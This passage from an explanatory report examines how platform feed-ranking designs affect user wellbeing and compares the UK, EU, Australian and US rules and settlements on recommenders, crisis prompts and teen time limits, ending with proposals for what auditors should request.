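| Monthly income per user | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| Users who leave each month | 2% | 1.8% |
| Average stay | 50 months | 55.6 months |
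| Total income per user | $500 | $528 |

The gentler feed earns nearly 6% more in the end, but its monthly income is lower for just over two years, and its total income doesn't catch up for almost five and a half years. A four-week product test would show a 5% loss of income and a difference of 0.2 percentage points in departures, so a manager with quarterly targets would probably reject the design.

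Cost helps to explain which designs companies adopt. Help prompts and settings panels cost very little, because the prompts appear on a small share of searches and few people open the panels. Giving watch time less weight costs more because it affects everyone's feed every day.

### The companies' case

Companies have commercial reasons to protect users. One is brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that would embarrass the advertiser, such as self-harm videos. This gives a platform a good reason to remove such videos but a weaker one to promote supportive content, because a recovery story earns the platform no advertising revenue if advertisers avoid every post that mentions suicide.

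Platforms also adopt these designs to gain trust. People who regret the time they spend on an app may delete it, and parents who distrust it may keep their children off it. But unless someone checks whether a safety feature works, a company can gain trust just by announcing it.

Companies can also fairly say that they are not health services and can't examine anyone. Measuring users' wellbeing carries a legal risk too, because a finding that a feed makes some teenagers worse off could become evidence in a lawsuit. Companies that don't measure wellbeing avoid creating such evidence. A rule requiring every large platform to measure it would remove that advantage.

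Competition makes these designs harder to adopt. When Meta (2026) announced new limits for teenagers, it said they would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. Meta would benefit if its rivals did so, but the argument is sound, because teenagers who reach a two-hour limit on one app can spend a third hour on another.

### Britain

In Britain, the regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023 that call for crisis information in response to searches about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. This applies only to large general search engines, those with more than 7 million monthly users in the country. In the December 2024 code on illegal content, which covers suicide, Ofcom asks these search engines to prominently display a helpline and links to supportive information from a reputable organisation. The April 2025 children's code for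 search services adds self-harm and eating disorders.

A company that follows the codes counts as meeting the related legal duties, but it may use other measures if it can show that they also meet the duties. The search codes don't cover the search boxes inside TikTok or Pinterest, which come under a separate children's code for social platforms. That code recommends directing children to support when they search for such content.

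A search engine can follow the crisis-information measure by showing a phone number and a link, the kind of prompt with the weakest supporting evidence. The company doesn't have to address people's fears about calling, as Koko did, or find out whether anyone calls.

The children's code for social platforms goes further on feeds. Where the risk is medium or high, the recommender should keep content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and make some other harmful content less prominent, including posts that promote hopelessness and despair. Large platforms should also let children say that they don't want a recommended post. These measures protect only users whom the platform treats as children, so they don't cover distressed young adults.

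### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess risks that their design creates, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, and lists testing and adapting the recommender among the possible measures. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

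The European Commission has used the risk duties against addictive design. In 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night, and that people could dismiss its screen-time tools too easily. It suggested that TikTok change its basic design, including the recommender.

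The company can respond to the provisional finding before the Commission makes a final decision. The finding still shows how a general duty can cover the ranking formula, which a duty to remove illegal posts can't. The Commission also treated time spent at night as a warning sign, although that time counts as success when a feed is ranked for engagement.

### Australia

Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that companies must reduce the risk of harm before it occurs. The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million (US$72 million), about 0.04% of Meta's annual revenue. The Greens, whose votes the government needed, got the maximum raised to 5% of global revenue, or about $10 billion for Meta. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue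 big tech* (Stan, 2026) adds that the law gives users a right to sue.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, the September announcement of the government's plan, says platforms must ask new and existing users whether they want to see personalised recommendations first or the friends and creators they follow. Hutchinson described the plan as a switch to chronological feeds by default, but the law doesn't make that switch. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out that choosing the followed accounts determines whose posts appear but not their order. The law should make the choice last, whereas many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return people to recommendations at the next visit.

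The duty has a 12-month transition, and the government is still consulting on the detailed rules for feeds. Companies may also hesitate to rebuild their products for a law that the opposition has promised to repeal if it wins the 2028 election.

The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists material that encourages suicide or self-harm as seriously harmful to everyone, but lists material that encourages disordered eating as harmful only to children. Unless the minister adds disordered-eating material to the first list, an adult with anorexia would have less protection under the duty than a suicidal adult.

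The draft also presumes that every recommender has "negative behavioural impacts". It defines a recommender as a feature that selects material using any information tied to a person's account, and would ban them for under-16s on social media. The definition covers both a feed that learns from watch time and one that acts on a teenager's request to see less about dieting, so a company would gain nothing under this clause by building the second, better feed.

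Companies would only have to do what is "reasonably practicable", weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm against cost and privacy. The clause doesn't specify whether lost advertising revenue counts as a cost. If it does, a company could argue that the designs most likely to reduce compulsive use are too expensive.

### Meta's settlement with American states

In the United States, lawsuits have forced more change than legislation. Dozens of states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by young people and misleading the public about the risks. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, recounts that the two sides filed an agreement on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial involving four of the states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement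 with Meta* (2026) summarises the terms for users under 18:

- A daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- No notifications by default at night or during school hours.
- No counts of likes or reactions, and no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.
- The option of a feed that isn't personalised.
- A better way to report harmful content, with a response to 90% of reports within six hours.

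The time limits are the strongest of these terms because the software enforces them. In the trials where young adults were told to use social media less, most exceeded their limits. Hiding like counts will probably do less, since Meta's own research found that it slightly reduced social comparison and had no effect on general wellbeing. The non-personalised feed is optional, and few people change default settings.

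To address competition, the agreement also lowers the daily limit to one hour and sets the night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms accept similar terms. But TikTok gains nothing by volunteering, because it can attract the teenagers whom Instagram shuts out at night. It would need a lawsuit against it or a law that applies to it as a reason to join.

Meta will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to figures from New Jersey's attorney general in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Florida's attorney general, who did not join, called the sum "peanuts". Meta will make the payments over ten years, according to California's summary, so the maximum is about $1.7 billion a year. On the rough assumption above, Meta would lose more than that from a 1% fall in use.

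Besides the settlement money, Meta faces pressure from other lawsuits. New Mexico, also outside the agreement, beat Meta at trial earlier in the year. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, notes that thousands of cases brought by individuals and school districts continue. EPIC also objects that the settlement doesn't change the underlying data practices. Meta can still use predicted engagement to rank what a teenager sees during their two hours.

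### What each rule requires

| Rule | Avoiding harm | Offering help | Giving a choice | Proving results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK codes for search | Yes, for children | Crisis information on large search engines | No | No |
| UK children's code for social platforms | Yes | Support for children who search | Children can reject recommended posts | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, including risks to mental wellbeing | Only if the company chooses it to reduce a risk | A feed without profiling | Yearly audits of compliance |
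| Australia's duty of care | Yes | Depends on the tools the minister requires | Choice of default feed | Companies must keep their measures effective |
| Meta's settlement | Yes, mainly through time limits | None in California's summary | A non-personalised feed for teenagers | An auditor checks compliance |

Platforms still focus mainly on avoiding harm, as they did when Vasan and Johansen complained about these priorities in 2021. Avoiding harm is easier to write into law than providing benefits, because a regulator can identify a harmful post more easily than a missing benefit.

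None of these rules explicitly requires a company to show that its users feel or function better. Australia's comes closest. According to the September announcement, platforms must document what they do about the risks they identify and ensure that the measures stay effective. But if the regulator accepts a fall in reports of harmful posts as evidence of effectiveness, a company could comply without asking users about their wellbeing.

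### Chronological defaults or long-term value

Some campaigners and legislators want to go further than Australia and make personalised feeds opt-in. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred this. In Ireland, People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a stricter proposal for video-sharing services, which would ban recommender algorithms for anyone under 18 or of unknown age and require adults to opt in before services could use profiling to recommend videos to them.

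The best argument for a chronological default is that it is easy to check. Anyone can see whether the newest post comes first, without having to trust a company's definition of wellbeing. A feed that ignores watch time also can't start showing someone more videos about depression because they paused on one.

A chronological feed of followed accounts doesn't protect people from the accounts they already follow. Someone with anorexia who follows many people competing to lose weight will see all their posts, with none demoted. The feed also rewards frequent posting. If a person follows 50 accounts, and one posts 40 times a day while the others post once, that account supplies 45% of the feed. Supportive content from strangers disappears unless the person searches for it. Experiments have found that chronological feeds reduce use and can contain more untrustworthy material, but have not shown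 that they improve wellbeing.

A "non-personalised" feed can also include popular videos. The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* reports that TikTok's European version shows these as well as videos from followed accounts. Selecting videos by popularity doesn't respond to a person's low mood, but it still favours whatever holds the most people's attention.

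The alternative is a rule that rewards platforms for ranking content by long-term user value, the aim that Moehring and colleagues recommend. Under such a rule, platforms could keep the benefits of personalisation and still use designs that help distressed people. But companies could define value to suit themselves, for instance by presenting habitual use as satisfaction.

A regulator can avoid most of this by requiring a test and leaving the ranking formula to the company. Each large platform would keep a random group of consenting users on a comparison feed for a year, then report both groups' scores on an established wellbeing scale. The test would need to include enough people with low wellbeing to analyse their results separately. The company would lose some engagement in one group, but far less than if the regulator imposed an untested default on everyone.

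People should have a lasting option to see only accounts they follow, because they are entitled to refuse personalisation even if it would be good for them. That entitlement doesn't justify making the option everyone's default. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, also argues that chronological order shouldn't be the end point. It favours open networks that separate the social network from the ranking of its posts, as Bluesky does for users of feeds like MySky.

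Researchers could collect better evidence during Australia's transition. Platforms have to notify existing users of the choice, and could do so in random order over several months while researchers compare people notified early with those still waiting. But few people may switch. If one in ten did, and switching improved their wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations, the average difference between the groups would be 0.006 standard deviations, and the study would need about 440,000 people in each group. Randomising which feed people get if they ignore the notice would probably lead far more people to change feeds, but the law would have to allow it.

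### What an auditor should ask for

Auditors will soon have more access than outside researchers have had. Meta's auditor will get extensive information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The Australian draft has provisions for approved researchers, a scheme for access to data, and "sock puppet" identities, the usual term for invented accounts like the ones that Jamie and colleagues ran on TikTok. To tell whether a wellbeing design works, an auditor could ask for these records:

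- **The ranking weights before and after launch.** If a company announces a feed that puts wellbeing first but watch time counts for as much as before, little has changed.
- **How many people the design reaches.** The auditor needs the number of eligible searches or users, the share who got the feature, the countries and languages that have it, and whether it is on by default.
- **Detection errors.** These should include missed cases as well as false alarms, for each language and at the rate of distress on the real platform.
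- **Results at all four outcome levels.** The company should also show when it chose its main measure and how many people dropped out.
- **Separate results for vulnerable people.** Pinterest's 88% fall in reports of self-harm content would mean much more alongside the number of such posts seen by people who search for them.
- **The experiments the company abandoned.** Each record should give the effect on users, the effect on engagement, and who decided not to launch.

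The last item would be the hardest to obtain and probably the most informative. Suppose a company tested 20 changes that improved users' wellbeing, then launched all eight that reduced time spent by less than 0.5% and none of the 12 that reduced it by more. The auditor would then know roughly how much engagement the company was willing to lose for its users' wellbeing, whatever it claimed publicly. Regulators would need to protect companies that keep such records honestly, because otherwise the safest course for companies is to stop running the experiments.
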